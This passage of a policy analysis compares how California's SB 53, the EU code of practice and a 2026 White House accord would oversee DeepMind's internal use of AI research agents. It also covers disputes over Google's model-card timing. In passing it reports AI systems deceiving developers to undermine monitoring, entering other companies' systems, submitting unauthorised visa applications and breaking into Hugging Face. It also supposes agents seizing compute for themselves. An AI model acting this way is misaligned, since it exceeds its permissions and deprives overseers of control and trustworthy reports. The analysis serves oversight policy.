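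Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the law's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a kind the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control.

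The duty to comply gives a company's own rules legal force. If Google skipped the approval that its *Frontier Safety Framework* requires for high-risk internal use of a model at a critical capability level, it could break California law as well as its own policy.

The law also covers internal use. A company's framework has to describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight. But the law sets no minimum amount of oversight, so a company can comply by describing little oversight and doing what it described. It can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public would not learn of it if the company relaxed its oversight without changing the framework.

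Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Google must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. Harm is still not required when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Gemini's entry into three companies' systems in May 2026 would probably not have qualified, because it apparently involved neither damage nor deception. A model that deceives Google well would also delay the report,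 because the 15 days begin only when Google discovers the deception.

The state's Attorney General enforces the law, according to the California Legislature's analysis (2025). ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This description fits internal use, where an official who receives only a summary has little to compare it with.

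Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Alphabet plans to spend roughly $390,000 a minute on AI in 2026, so the maximum penalty for a violation equals less than three minutes of that spending. A public lawsuit by the Attorney General would probably harm Google far more by damaging its reputation.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about internal practice. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection. The specialists who assess Gemini's risks should qualify if they work in California, but the law may not cover DeepMind's many staff in London. A researcher outside those roles who notices that nobody reads the agents' logs any more might have to rely on other laws.

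One clause could apply even to remarks like Kavukcuoglu's. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A promise about the future is hard to call false when it is made. But if Google stopped supervising its agents and an executive then told a newspaper that people still oversaw them, the Attorney General could check whether that statement was true.

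### The EU code of practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and Google signed it that summer. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Following the code is one way to show that they do. The code's safety and security chapter lists loss of control among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

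Before releasing such a model in the EU, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe how it uses the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Neither California's law nor the White House accord requires such direct disclosure of how one Gemini model helps to build the next.

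The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its justification no longer holds, for instance because the model's use has changed materially. It must usually send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

The code is weaker for a model that never leaves the company. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a model of the company's own that it uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The preamble doesn't settle whether a model whose agents design the next Gemini is essential to a product. A regulator could argue that it is, and Google could reply that customers buy the finished Gemini and never use the model that helped to build it.

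The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was about $400 billion. The maximum fine on that much revenue would be about $12 billion, roughly 12,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission would be very unlikely to impose that for a late update, but managers would take even a small fraction of it seriously.

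### The White House accord

Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Google on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The six signatory companies agreed to have strong internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run the controls, an external auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

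The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, but only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. None of these deadlines had passed by 6 December, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

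The accord's wording fits models used internally quite well. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for controls to "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". That wording does not limit the controls to released models, so an auditor could reasonably ask to see how DeepMind supervises its research agents.

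Much then depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her concern is sound because Google will choose its auditor, who will report to a committee of Google's own board. An auditor who checks only that a monitoring program exists would learn much less than one who picks 50 of last month's experiments and asks who looked at each. Standards have begun to appear, including a framework for safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, but the accord's public terms do not specify which one an auditor should use.

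The agreement also carries no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. Some executives may fear that more than a fine of $1 million, but the pressure depends on the mood of one administration.

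In October the task force also told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

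### More compute for the agents, and no new model

Suppose that in January 2027 DeepMind raises the agents' share of its experimental compute from 10% to 80%, and its researchers stop approving experiments and read a weekly summary instead. Suppose also that Google releases no new model. This would fit Kavukcuoglu's promise, because people could still stop the work.

SB 53 wouldn't require Google to tell the public about the change. The law requires a public report when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, and Google has deployed none. The change also isn't a critical safety incident. Google wouldn't have to amend its Framework either, because the Framework doesn't limit how much compute agents may control.

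The remaining source is the confidential summary. If the next one were due on 31 March, the Office of Emergency Services could learn of the change 80 days after it happened. At 400 experiments a night, the agents would have run 32,000 by then. The summary might not mention compute, since the law doesn't list what it must contain. There would also be nothing new to summarise if Google's staff had not reassessed the risk.

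Under the EU code, Google's obligations depend on which model runs the agents. If Google already sells the model in Europe, it has to consider whether its earlier justification still holds now that the model's use has changed. If that justification relied on researchers approving experiments, it has clearly failed, and Google would owe the AI Office an update within a reasonable time. If Google had argued instead that the model was incapable of acting unnoticed, it could say that the change makes no difference. If the agents run on an unreleased model, Google does not owe a Model Report until it brings that model to market, and by then the agents may have finished the work.

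The accord would require no report, because the agents did what managers told them to and so did not go rogue. If the agents had taken the extra 70 percentage points for themselves, the October directive would presumably apply, though the practical effect on oversight could be much the same. Google's auditor might notice the change, but the accord's public terms would not require the auditor to tell anyone outside the company.

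| | SB 53 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, through the company's own framework and confidential summaries | Yes for models on the EU market, doubtful for others | Apparently, through internal controls |
| Who checks | Attorney General, with reports from the Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | An auditor the company hires, and a board committee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | None |
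| Report in the example | A confidential summary, if Google assessed the risk | A confidential update, if the agents' model is on sale and the change undermines Google's case | None |

The EU code is therefore the most likely to produce a report about the change itself, though no instrument would guarantee one. California could close much of the gap by asking for each summary to include the share of experimental compute that agents control and the share of their experiments that a person has reviewed.

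Courts could do little at this stage, because a decision to review fewer experiments may harm nobody for months, or ever. By contrast, the class action against OpenAI that Duball describes had a victim from the start, since the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When Google published its safety reports

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best evidence of how Google interprets a voluntary promise. Google made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, including one to report on significant new models, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

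Google replied that the March version was experimental and that it published model cards when models became generally available. It also said it had tested the model for safety and was keeping its commitments. The model became generally available in June, so by Google's interpretation the card was early.

That reading is coherent, but it gives the company too much control over the deadline. Ordinary users could try the "experimental" model within days, and the label didn't make it any less capable of harm. Both sides could keep their position indefinitely because nobody had the authority to decide what counted as a release. The 2026 accord has the same weakness, since a company and the White House could disagree about what counts as an adequate control or a finished audit.

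SB 53 is clearer. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, even if it calls the model experimental, and it must publish the report by then. If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google would very probably have had to publish on the day it released the model, provided the model was above the compute threshold.

Google published the full safety report for Argon on 13 October 2026, the day the model became generally available and about two weeks after selected cyber defenders got access. This was an improvement and met the standard Google set out in 2025, but the report was late again by the critics' standard, though only a small group of trusted users had the model in the meantime.

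Whether the law required Google to publish a report depends on why the defenders had Argon. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. If the defenders were mainly testing Argon for Google, Google owed no report. If they were mainly using it to find and patch flaws in their own software, which is how Google presented its value to them, Google had deployed it and owed at least a brief public summary at the start, though the long report could still have come later.

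A good argument for leniency is that a strict deadline could discourage releasing a powerful model to a few careful users first, which is safer than releasing it to everyone. But Argon's first users received it without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work, which is a reason to publish its main test results sooner.

Outsiders could argue about both models because they could see that the models were in use and that a report was missing. If DeepMind's researchers stopped reviewing their agents' experiments, outsiders would see neither a launch nor a missing public document.
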